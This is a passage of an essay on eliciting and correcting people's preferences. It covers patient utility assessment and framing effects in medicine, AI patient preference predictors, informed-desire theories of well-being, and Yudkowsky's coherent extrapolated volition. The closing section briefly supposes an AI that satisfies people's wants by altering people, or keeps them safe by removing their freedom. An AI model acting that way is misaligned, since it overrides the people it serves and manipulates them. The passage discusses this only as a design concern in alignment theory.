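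Neither study was large, and neither followed patients to see whether the recommended treatment suited them. But they show that the treatment with the best survival figures can be wrong for a substantial minority. Similarly, Doubilet and McNeil (1982) calculated that surgery for stomach cancer lengthens life on average for patients up to the age of 80, and recommended the operation for those who are neutral towards risk or welcome it. A longer average life isn't enough to decide whether surgery is right for a patient who dreads dying in the operating theatre.

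The studies collected in *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* suggest that doctors would often get patients' utilities wrong if they supplied them without an interview, sometimes favouring treatment more than patients do and sometimes less. In one study, 80% of physicians but 50% of patients preferred 24 months on an immunotherapy with frequent severe side effects to three pain-free months without treatment. In another, 18% of physicians and 42% of patients thought six months of chemotherapy worthwhile for one extra month of life.

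Medical software can also make recommendations without information about a patient's values. *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (L.A. Times, 2026), written by two physicians, describes a retired teacher who arrived frightened after an AI symptom checker had favoured an invasive heart procedure. The teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren, and medication with monitoring suited those aims better. The physicians argue that AI can calculate probabilities but can't determine what they mean to a particular person. But the symptom checker had included no questions about the teacher's aims, and a program can give a patient a standard gamble as easily as a doctor can.

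### The same odds in different words

A bigger worry is that people's answers depend on how the question is worded. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 outpatients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer, and gave them figures for its treatments. Some read how many people out of 100 would be alive at each point, as below, and others read how many would have died.

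| | Alive after treatment | Alive after one year | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% of respondents chose radiation when they read about survival and 44% when they read about deaths. Cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero apparently impresses people more than raising immediate survival from 90% to 100%. The wording affected physicians as much as patients.

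This is awkward for belief correction, because the two groups had the same outcomes and the same odds. Neither a mistaken credence nor a difference in what they wanted explains the gap. If the wording pushed everyone in the same direction, then 18% would choose radiation under either wording, 56% would choose surgery under either wording, and the remaining 26% would switch depending on the wording. It's hard to say which utility function the doctor should hold fixed for that 26%.

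The 1982 study found two other effects, which can be interpreted more charitably. More respondents chose surgery when the researchers named the treatments than when they left them anonymous. Respondents may have had their own ideas about surgery that the printed figures didn't displace, in which case the credences that the exercise was meant to exclude still influenced their choices. More respondents also chose surgery when they read average life expectancies instead of the chances of surviving to each point in time. But an average doesn't show the early deaths, and anyone who shares Clara's values would have good reason to choose differently after seeing them.

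Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, raise problems with the lotteries themselves. A 50% chance of dying in a week might produce a less cautious curve than a 50% chance of dying immediately. A patient whose religion forbids suicide may resist any gamble on instant death, and so seem more risk-averse than they are. Another may think a quick death under anaesthetic is a good way to die, but be unable to express this when the lotteries offer only years of life. People who have just learned that they are seriously ill may also be too frightened to think about their families or anything else beyond their own survival.

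Psychologists who study constructed preferences take this criticism further. They argue that many people have no settled utility for, say, life without a voice until someone asks, and that they construct an answer during the interview from whatever the question brings to mind. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein (2005) point out that rating scales and standard gambles are supposed to measure the same underlying preferences, yet the treatment that decision analysts recommend often varies with the method. Researchers also got significantly different results when they looked for the point of indifference by changing one option steadily than when they jumped back and forth between high and low values.

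Defenders of elicitation mostly accept these findings and propose better interviews. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues hoped that doctors and patients who knew about framing would be less prone to it. Kahneman and Tversky give some reason to doubt this. They asked people to choose between a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 lives and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. When they described the same programmes by the number who would die, only 22% chose it. People who gave conflicting answers were puzzled, but still felt drawn to both answers after rereading the questions. Using one standard format would remove the inconsistency, but someone has to pick the format, and for lung cancer the choice between survival and mortality figures could determine the treatment.

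Kahneman and Tversky advise asking about a preference in more than one way to see whether it stays the same. Bursztajn and Hamm likewise want doctors to have several methods, along with something like a good psychiatric interview to help a frightened patient think, and they consider disagreement between methods informative. *Unlocking Patient Preferences* (2026) argues for having patients choose between hypothetical treatments that differ in benefits, risks and side effects, to support decisions that doctor and patient make together.

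These replies seem right for many patients, because the utilities needn't be exact. Clara should choose radiation as long as 8.5 years is worth more than 0.90 to her. If three methods give values of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97, the differences don't affect her choice. If one of them gives 0.88, the doctor has learned that the decision is close for her and that nobody should settle it for her by calculation.

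### Forecasts hidden in the utilities

A patient can also give the same answer every time and still be mistaken, because valuing a state of health they have never experienced requires guessing what it would be like. Studies of adaptation have generally found that healthy people rate disabilities as worse than people who have them do. In *Speech and Survival*, Wise, Fried and colleagues raised the related objection that none of the larynx study's volunteers had the disease.

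The guess can change which treatment is better. As a rough calculation, suppose being alive with a voice after three years counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and survival is 60% with surgery and 35% with radiation. Surgery is then better for anyone who values life without a voice above about 0.58, so a firefighter who imagines it at 0.5 should choose radiation. But the 0.5 is partly a belief, like Fred's wish for box A, and it was a bad forecast if the same firefighter would come to rate life without a voice at 0.8 after a year of living that way. Improving the survival figures but keeping the 0.5 would then preserve the mistake.

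*Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* compared patients with the professionals who care for them. Only 20% of the patients would give up any life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life, while 46% of the professionals thought their patients would. The patients' share was similar to that of McNeil's healthy volunteers, but those volunteers were accepting a much larger loss of survival. This suggests that healthy volunteers may value speech more than patients do.

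Telling the firefighter how people without a larynx rate their lives could correct the forecast too, but a high rating, such as 0.8, could have either of two causes. These people may have discovered that life without speech is better than they had expected, which is a fact the firefighter lacks. Or they may have stopped caring about the things they could no longer do, in which case their values have changed, and the firefighter might not want to adopt the new ones.

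### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors can't elicit the values of a patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia. In many countries the law or medical ethics then calls for substituted judgment, in which a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to make the decision the patient would have made. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* reports that most people leave no written instructions. A review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* found that surrogates guess wrong in roughly a third of cases. *I Wish I Knew* cites evidence that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know, but doesn't clearly make them more accurate.

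People don't always follow a patient's written instructions either. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) reports a survey in which 5,965 people advised the surrogates of imaginary patients. When the patient had asked in writing for life-sustaining treatment, respondents recommended it for 66.3% of patients without dementia and 41.0% of those with it.

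The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 that a statistical model could do better. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes their plan, in which researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A patient preference predictor would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose.

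Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working patient preference predictor, using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on the kind of information in medical records, and a third on richer details of what each person cared about. Each model predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Accuracy reached up to 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners. But partners predict these choices poorly, and accuracy on a yes-or-no question also depends on how evenly the answers are split. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a program that always predicted yes would be 65% accurate.

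Critics of Rid and Wendler's plan objected that a prediction from other people's answers doesn't respect the patient as an individual. So Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), training a language model on material such as the patient's own emails, health records and questionnaires. Starke and Jox replied in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024) that such a model might default to the most common opinions in its original training data, and that respecting someone's autonomy requires understanding their reasons. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma even if nobody knows why. They also think a model could point to evidence for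 people to weigh, such as an old email saying he would never want to live like a friend's father who could not communicate after a stroke. They had not finished their own prototype by April 2026.

People change their minds, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways nobody could have foreseen. Predictions are also hard to test. Researchers can compare them with the answers of people who can still state their preferences, but an unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction, and one who recovers may have been changed by the illness.

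If the aim is to correct mistaken beliefs, most of these systems also predict the wrong thing. Whether someone wants resuscitation depends partly on how often they think it works. If the people in the survey overestimate its success, a model that predicts their choices perfectly will reproduce the error. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, came closer to isolating people's values. They created 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient chose 48 times between two treatments, with the expected survival, the chance of surviving long term, the health limitations and the cost stated. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4, now a very old model, predicted the other 20 with about 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53%. Since the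 questions state the odds, a model that learned these trade-offs could in principle apply them to the real odds of an actual patient.

Substituted judgment doesn't specify whether to take that step. Suppose a man wrote to his daughter that he would never want resuscitation, because he believed that it nearly always causes brain damage. A predictor trained on his letters will predict that he would refuse it. A doctor who knows the true odds has to decide whether to follow the preference the man wrote down or the one he would have had if he had known those odds.

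## What a person would want if fully informed: Harsanyi, Railton and their critics

The economist John Harsanyi would have gone by what the writer of that letter would have wanted had he known the odds. In a 1977 paper that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Harsanyi contrasts people's manifest preferences, which their behaviour shows, with their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for a rational choice. Harsanyi (1992), in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, calls these informed preferences and defines them more briefly as what a person would prefer if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and thinks medicine B is better than medicine A, but A is the best treatment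 and B hardly works. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A.

Belief correction gives the same answer for Ron, who wants to get well and is wrong only about the drugs. The 1977 definition goes further. Someone in a rage may know all the facts and still want revenge, and a calmer state of mind would remove that desire without changing any probabilities.

Harsanyi was a utilitarian, known for a theorem about adding up people's utilities, so he had to say which utilities to add. In the 1977 paper he calls it absurd to think we have as much duty to satisfy people's utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. But he also defends "preference autonomy", the principle that what is good for a person ultimately depends only on that person's own wants. Correcting people's factual beliefs lets him hold both views, because he can call Ron's choice a mistake by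 Ron's own standards. Harsanyi later adds that we have no rational grounds for defining another person's interests by our own values, and that he can hardly imagine what an argument for doing so would look like.

Harsanyi leaves preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the social total even when they don't depend on a false belief, so he would ignore Fred's wish to kill Steve without trying to correct it. Knowing someone's informed preference also doesn't give anyone the right to enforce it. He thinks we may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink, but may use force only if the damage to the drinker would be utterly intolerable or innocent bystanders would suffer serious harm.

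### Facts and attitudes

In Harsanyi's "factual-assumptions model", a preference rests partly on factual assumptions, which we can correct while leaving the rest of the preference alone. People choosing between two options start from assumptions about the desirable features of each. Some features are desirable in themselves, such as the quality of the music at a concert, and others are useful for something else, such as the chance to meet friends there. How much a feature matters depends on the person's attitudes, which come from temperament, experience and social influence, but whether an option has the feature is a question of fact. The preference the person forms by weighing these features is informed only if the assumptions are true and cover all the important facts.

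Suppose a concertgoer rates the music at concert A as 5, the music at concert B as 7, and meeting her friends as 4. She is 90% sure that her friends are going to A and knows that they aren't going to B. She prefers A because it scores 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6, while B scores 7. If the true chance of finding her friends at A is only 20%, A scores 5.8 and her informed preference is for B. Her ratings of music and company are the same in both calculations, so in this form the model only corrects her beliefs.

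Correct information is the same for everyone, so Harsanyi concludes that any differences between people's informed preferences must come from their attitudes. This limits how others can criticise a person's choice. Suppose Peter chooses to become a historian rather than a mathematician. An observer may tell him that he has misjudged his talent, the job market or how long his interest will last. But if Peter doesn't care which subject is nobler, the observer cannot call his choice wrong on the ground that mathematics is nobler.

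In a note, Harsanyi admits a difficulty with "correct information". The observer has no direct access to the facts, and can only work out what Peter would prefer if Peter's beliefs matched the observer's own best information. In practice, then, a "fully informed" Peter is one who knows what the observer knows, and two observers who know different things will attribute different informed preferences to him. When Peter asks himself the same question, he uses the information he already acts on, so he will find that his informed preferences are exactly his actual ones. Harsanyi says the observer likewise has to use their own subjective probabilities when making forecasts.

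Taken literally, the definition also gives bad advice in the case of the trapped miners. The rescuer should block neither shaft, but a rescuer with all the facts would always block one. Harsanyi avoids this problem when he measures how well a life satisfies someone's informed preferences. He says nobody can really predict the future, so the measurement should use a list of likely scenarios with a reasonable probability for each.

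Harsanyi suggests two ways of finding out another person's informed preferences. One is to reason from the preferences the person already has. If medicine A has important advantages by Ron's own standards and no significant drawbacks, Ron would very probably choose it if he knew this. The other is to ask knowledgeable people. If most of them value something highly from experience, Harsanyi thinks we can reasonably assume that someone with no interest in it would value it too if better informed, unless some disability prevents them from enjoying it. This second method replaces the person's utilities with other people's. It would treat a contented hermit's lack of interest in friends as either ignorance or a disability, and he would find it hard to show that it was a matter of taste.

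### Addiction and spurious preferences

Drug addiction is a good test because addicts often know the facts. They know that the drug may ruin their health and family life, that they enjoy it, and that withdrawal will be unpleasant. For Harsanyi, an addict's informed preference is whatever they conclude after carefully considering these facts, even if they lack the willpower to act on it. He describes a heavy smoker, Jack, who has decided to quit but still lights up. Jack's desire to smoke may be stronger in the sense that he feels it more intensely, and it controls his behaviour. But he would rather satisfy his desire to quit, and Harsanyi counts only this ranking as his preference. Jack has sought medical help, which Harsanyi takes as a sign that he is sincere.

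Jack's case shows that correct probabilities are not enough. If we inferred his utilities from his smoking and then gave him perfect information about cancer, we might still calculate that he should go on smoking.

If people reflect carefully and decide to keep taking an addictive drug, Harsanyi accepts their decision. Most dying patients on addictive painkillers would presumably decide this way. Sigmund Freud, in his last and very painful illness, refused strong painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly. Harsanyi regards that as Freud's decision to make.

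Harsanyi is less deferential about what he calls spurious preferences, which he doesn't count as preferences at all. They include a neurotic's urge to wash his hands dozens of times a day and the fashionable tastes that people talk themselves into. Such preferences are hard to recognise. Harsanyi's rule of thumb is that the more pointless and incomprehensible the behaviour, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance. He applies this to a man imagined by the philosopher John Rawls who spends all his time counting blades of grass. But if the man is calm and well informed and has no wish to stop, he passes the test that Harsanyi set for addicts. To exclude him, an observer has to decide that counting grass isn't worth wanting, which is the kind of judgement that preference autonomy was meant to rule out.

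### Ng's argument for happiness

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1999 that Harsanyi should have gone further, because the reasons for favouring informed preferences over actual ones are also reasons for favouring happiness over informed preferences. The argument has four steps.

1. If ignorance leads people to prefer something that is bad for them, ethics should set that preference aside.
2. Once people are informed, their preferences can depart from their own happiness only because they care about others or because they are irrational.
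3. Concern for others should not count, because the happiness of those others is already in the total.
4. Irrational preferences should not count either, for the same reason as ignorant ones.

That leaves only each person's happiness. The third step is about double counting. Suppose a mother's own happiness is 5 and her child's is 8. Her concern for the child adds half of the child's happiness to her utility, over and above any pleasure she gets from it. Adding up their preferences gives 5 + 4 + 8 = 17, which counts the child's happiness one and a half times. Adding up their happiness gives 5 + 8 = 13.

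This is a fair point, but Harsanyi doesn't have to change his theory, because he already excludes what he calls external preferences from the social total while leaving them in each person's own utility function. He should disagree with the second and fourth steps. Freud knew what the painkillers would do, and his stated reason had nothing to do with anyone else, so Ng would have to call him irrational. That assumes happiness is the only thing it is rational to want for oneself, which is the point in dispute. Harsanyi thinks people want real success, love and respect, and would not accept the illusion of them even if they could never tell the difference. Fred, who wants a diamond and would be just as happy with a glass copy, is a small example. A defender of Ng could say that evolution gave us such wants because they helped our ancestors survive, and that they have no authority over us, but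 evolution also gave us our liking for pleasure.

### From better facts to a better-informed self

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a different kind of test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). As Harsanyi describes it, people take one of their desires and repeatedly picture, over some period and as vividly as they can, the likely consequences of satisfying it and of leaving it unsatisfied. Brandt calls this cognitive psychotherapy, and he counts a desire as rational if it survives. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses Brandt's case of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, who is supposed to ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

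Unlike belief correction, Brandt's procedure can change a person's utilities, and it treats whatever desires result from it as rational. Harsanyi finds this unacceptable. An addict's craving that survived the procedure would count as rational even if the addict had concluded that life would be much better without the drug. Harsanyi asks why such a person should not then try medication, hypnosis or behaviour therapy.

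Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of their own body, mind, history and circumstances. Something is good for A if this improved version, A+, would want A to want it. In Railton's example, Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear fluids would soon help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

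Lonnie's case doesn't require all this. He wants to settle his stomach and has a false belief about milk, so correcting that belief would be enough. Railton says the idea came from work on probability by Richard Jeffrey, whose theory of desirability appeared earlier. We can ask someone how likely a sample of uranium is to decay at a certain rate, and then how likely they would think it if they knew all the relevant physics. Railton treats wants in a similar way. He also insists that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, not because of Lonnie-Plus's opinion. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would hold that opinion.

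Railton treats A+, the fully informed version of a person A, as an adviser on what A should want in A's actual situation, including A's ignorance, rather than as a role model for A to copy. A simpler theory would define what is good for you as whatever you would want for yourself if you were fully informed, but being fully informed changes what you need. As Railton points out, A+ has no use for more information, while A may need it badly. Similarly, someone who knew how every detective novel ended would have little reason to read one, but detective novels could still be good for the rest of us. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy, and *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents Railton's theory as an attempt to avoid it.

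Railton concedes that the fully informed A+ may fail to set aside the desires that come with knowing everything. He compares this to how asking people about their preferences can change them. Belief correction avoids the problem as long as the outcomes include what the person will know. A friend who has read the novel can assign a high utility to "reads it without knowing the ending" without anyone having to imagine a reader who knows everything.

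The philosopher James Griffin raised a related puzzle about a man who dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. If we say his informed preference is for caviar, we may serve him something he can't enjoy. Harsanyi replies that this describes the preference too loosely, because the man's informed preference is only for eating caviar with a trained palate.

### Can one mind know every life?

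In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that the whole approach is unworkable. On this approach, a fully informed version of you settles how good each possible life would be for you. To rank the lives fairly, this version must know what each is like to live, and some of that can be learned only by living it. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel recalls the example of first kisses. Each life open to you may contain a different first kiss, and your informed self must know what each would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone.

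If the informed self lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, each later life will feel different from how it would feel to you, because the informed self brings memories that you wouldn't have. It can have only one first kiss, for example. If it instead forgets each life before starting the next, it can experience a first kiss in every life, but it can't compare the lives because it remembers only one at a time. Its verdicts during the separate lives may also conflict. If all the memories return together at the end, the resulting mind is unlike any person who lived those lives, and it's not clear why its ranking should be accurate. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limits which the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Sobel also worried that a being with such powers might find our condition so pitiful that it would want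 us dead.

The easiest premise to doubt is that a fair ranking requires living every life. A person can know that a day with a good book is better than a day with toothache without having had the toothache. A defender can also give up the demand for a complete ranking and accept that an informed self may be able to compare most lives but not all of them. Many people would say that becoming a monk and becoming a jazz musician can't be ranked. Norlin (1995) suggests redefining full information as everything the person is capable of knowing. All three replies weaken the theory somewhat. Sobel (2009) still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, but doesn't claim to have answered the earlier objection.

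Only part of this argument affects belief correction. Belief correction compares only the outcomes of the available actions, so nobody who uses it has to rank every possible life. Clara compared 10 more years of life with 8.5, and she knew well enough what living another year was like. But the firefighter had to guess at the value of life without a voice, which he had never experienced.

*Becoming a Vampire*, by the philosopher L. A. Paul, centres on this problem. You can't know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one, so you can't compare that life with your present one when deciding whether to accept the bite. Knowing the exact probability that the bite will work doesn't help if you have no utility to multiply it by. The problem is probably not quite this bad, since the same reasoning would stop anyone from rationally deciding to try a new spice. You can treat how much you would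 like the result as another uncertain fact, and use what existing vampires say as evidence. But, as with patients who have lost their voices, the vampires' tastes may have changed after the event.

### Why listen to the adviser?

Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) considers choices that change who we are, such as whether to lead a religious or a secular life, or to go into business or the arts. Norlin's review sets out two arguments from the paper. One starts from the premise that something can be good for you only if it connects with what you care about. Your adviser, the fully informed version of you, may need emotional capacities that you lack to understand all your options, and those capacities bring concerns that you don't share. For example, a man without empathy might freely tell his friends their faults. His adviser can appreciate the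 discomfort this causes only by empathising with the friends, and so wants him to be gentler, but this advice may mean nothing to the man. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of himself wants him to order the chocolate pie.

Rosati also argues that such an adviser may be impossible. You can compare liquorice and peach ice cream because eating one doesn't change your taste in the other. But the blunt man has to decide whether to develop his sensitivity or stifle it, and normally only a certain kind of person can appreciate each life. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that no stable personality would remain to prefer one.

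Norlin isn't convinced that Rosati has shown the adviser to be impossible, and thinks only evidence could settle whether ordinary people would care what their advisers wanted. Norlin also points out that the arguments apply only to *full* information. Rosati uses a milder standard she calls ordinary optimal conditions, where a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Advice from someone in that state is much harder to dismiss.

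Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's motives include their ideals about what kind of person to be. If the blunt man already wishes he were kinder, his adviser is appealing to something he cares about. This reply is good only for people who have such a wish.

Rosati's objections don't apply to the case of Fred and the boxes, because the bystander who hands over box B is using Fred's own utilities. Fred may doubt that the bystander knows where the diamond is, but he can't object that finding it is someone else's goal.

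### What information causes and what it justifies

*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) begins with cases in which learning something clearly improves a desire. A thirsty man stops wanting a drink when he learns that the glass contains poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. It's natural to conclude that the information improved these desires, and that more information would improve them further.

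Loeb objects that these theories describe which desires information causes, not which desires it justifies. Learning that a glass contains poison gives a person a good reason not to drink from it. But Brandt and Railton's definitions refer to the desires a person would have after becoming informed, whether or not the information gave a good reason for them. Suppose a woman loves flying and believes that one flight in a million crashes, when the true figure is one in ten million. She learns the true figure, but Brandt's treatment also has her picture a crash vividly and repeatedly, and she becomes too frightened to board a plane. By his test her desire to fly was irrational, although what she learned about the odds counted in favour of flying.

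Harsanyi's addict is the reverse case, because he judges that the information justifies giving up the drug but still craves it. Brandt could answer that the fear of flying should also undergo the treatment, and that picturing thousands of safe landings would cure it. Perhaps it would, but then whether flying is good for her depends on how well the treatment works.

This objection doesn't apply to belief correction, because it only requires a calculation, and nobody has to actually receive the information. Calculating the woman's expected utility with the lower risk strengthens the case for flying. If we instead informed her and watched what she chose, we would be recording the information's effect on her, and the objection would apply again.

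### If wanting makes things good, why correct it?

Harsanyi, Brandt and Railton are often called subjectivists, because they think that what is good for people ultimately depends on what those people want. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asks what justifies a subjectivist in correcting anyone's wants. Sobel (2009) explains the challenge with Enoch's example of a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check the battery, because the time doesn't depend on what your watch shows. If the watch's reading somehow determined the time, the reading would be right whatever the state of the battery. Similarly, it makes sense to correct people's desires if desires are a means of detecting what is good, but if desires are what make things good, there seems to be nothing for them to get wrong.

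Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. They can rely on actual desires, and accept that a doomed marriage is good for a woman because she desperately wants it. Or they can appeal to informed desires, which give more believable answers, but subjectivism itself gives them no reason to do so. This dilemma would not have troubled Griffin, who, according to Shemmer (2011) in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, thinks it reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. Anyone who agrees can say that information helps us to detect value, but must give up the idea that wanting something makes it valuable.

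Sobel replies that a subjectivist can point to a different set of independent facts, about what the options would really be like. An ice-cream maker who wants to know which flavour you like best will clean your palate between tastings and change the order, so that you respond to the flavours themselves. She can do this without any idea of which flavour ought to win. Likewise, if the woman wants to marry a man who exists largely in her imagination, in one sense she doesn't want to marry the actual man. A subjectivist who thinks that wants matter therefore has good reason to ask what she would want if she saw him accurately.

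This seems a good answer, but it justifies less than some theorists want. It gives a reason to inform people about their options, but no obvious reason to make them calmer, kinder or more like the people they wish they were. It also relies on the hope of a "perfect forecast", a phrase from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, and Sobel himself argued in 1994 that no single mind could have such a forecast for every life. He acknowledges that an idealisation that can't guarantee the forecast loses this support.

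Enoch allows one exception, for philosophers who propose to replace our ordinary concept of value with a clearer one. Sobel notes that many informed-desire theorists, including Brandt and Railton, meant their accounts as proposals of this kind. This did not satisfy Enoch, who replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

The watch example is less of a problem for bare belief correction. Where the diamond is doesn't depend on what Fred wants, so there is a point in correcting his request for box A. The philosopher Donald Hubin holds a similar view. As Sobel describes it, Hubin gives authority only to what people actually want for its own sake, and uses information to show them how to get it. Enoch asks Hubin why those desires should count and others should not. One answer is that Fred himself would put his desire for the diamond ahead of his desire for the box, since he wants the box only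 for the sake of the diamond.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's theory runs into trouble with things people want for their own sake, which Hubin's method doesn't cover. In Zhuang's example, David is alone and miserable abroad. He thinks of turning on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Railton's theory implies that the festival is good for David if a fully informed David would want him to go. Zhuang asks how anyone could tell whether he would, and finds all three possible answers unsatisfactory. If we can't tell, the theory rests on David's own unexplained idea of what is good for him, and is circular. If we can tell because he already loves music, what is good for him depends on his state of mind, whereas Railton wanted it to be an independent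 fact. If we can tell only because he would come to love music once informed, that gives the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, no reason to go.

The second of these answers looks better than Zhuang allows. Railton calls a fact independent if it holds whether or not anyone believes it, and David's love of music meets that test even though it is a fact about his mind. The third is Rosati's worry again, which Harsanyi's treatment of caviar partly meets. Sending David to a festival once he has learned to love music is a different outcome from sending him when he would be bored, and an adviser who has to imagine being in David's actual condition would not choose the second.

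Zhuang notes that some philosophers, including Lin, think a theory of welfare doesn't need an idealised self. Sobel mentions a person who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, but would love it. One could say that pineapple is good for this person simply because they will actually like it when they eat it. That would also deal with the festival example without requiring an imaginary adviser's approval. But anyone deciding whether to buy the pineapple still has to predict whether they will like it, and a friend who knows their tastes may be able to estimate that probability more accurately.

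## Coherent extrapolated volition: the 2004 proposal and its critics

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should guess what everyone alive would want and act on the guesses that agree with one another. A friend who knows your tastes makes the same kind of guess, on a much smaller scale, about whether you would like pineapple. Yudkowsky wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to explain what such an AI should do if somebody knew how to give it a goal.

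Yudkowsky rejected the obvious alternative of giving the machine a list of good principles, because human psychology has hundreds of separate drives and a machine that served ten of them would ignore the rest. For example, it might keep everyone safe by taking away their freedom. The people who wrote the list might also have bad values without knowing it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives the example of ancient Greeks who build the machine and tell it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that even those Greeks could have used without ruining the future for their descendants.

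### Which clauses correct beliefs

The procedure predicts what people would wish under four conditions. Only one of these, that they "knew more", corrects beliefs in the way that leads Fred to box B.

Even this condition may not leave people's aims alone. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to kill game and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a pattern of on-and-off cells will eventually die out. The same person could have become either, so the post concludes that nobody has a set of values that they "really" want. One commenter replied that the two may share their basic aims, since the computer scientist probably enjoys a puzzle or wants the status of publishing the answer. Learning mathematics would then have changed only the hunter's idea of how to win status. In another of the post's examples,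 a hunter wants to feed his tribe but, after an education, wants to end poverty in a distant country instead. The reply works less well here, because the hunter may never have had a false belief about his tribe.

"Thought faster" changes people's reasoning. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to thinking better as well as longer, even with extra neurons. Arbital describes it as considering more arguments, and gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a rival family until a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations changes their mind. The talk has corrected a belief if they wanted revenge to make their own family safer, but it has changed what they want if they wanted revenge for its own sake.

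The clause "were more the people we wished we were" changes a person's character. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred hates Steve and plans to murder him, but also hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Such beings are a myth among Fred's people. When the machine predicts what would happen if Fred found this out, his wish to be free of hatred survives and grows stronger over the years. Correcting his belief therefore leaves Fred wanting both to kill Steve and to stop hating. He gives up the murder only once the machine reduces his hatred, so Yudkowsky is ranking Fred's wish about what kind of person to be above his wish to kill Steve. Most of us would agree with that ranking, but it doesn't correct a factual mistake.

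The last condition, "had grown up farther together", adds the influence people have on each other. Yudkowsky didn't want to predict what each of us would become after making every decision alone in a padded cell, and he hoped that social life would make the predicted people nicer. This condition can change beliefs, reasoning and character at once, and the result may depend on who talks to whom.

Two further phrases let people change the procedure. Before the machine determines what Fred wants, it determines which of his desires he would want it to count. It may also rewrite its own method, or replace itself, if people would want that.

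Belief correction needs a utility function to hold fixed, and the simplest plan would be to copy each person's utility function into the machine. The machine would need a copy because, if its goal were to satisfy whatever utility functions people happen to have, it could succeed by altering people until they were easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky (2004) explained in *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, a message to the SL4 mailing list that June, that the plan fails because people aren't expected utility maximisers. Some of their decisions, such as whether to look for the best option or settle for a good enough one, are hard to describe as maximising expected utility. He wanted the machine to treat a person as a process that produces decisions, and to work out what humankind would decide rather than what it would want. He considered this the more general question because expected utility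 theory originally deduced what people want from decisions that meet certain rules of consistency.

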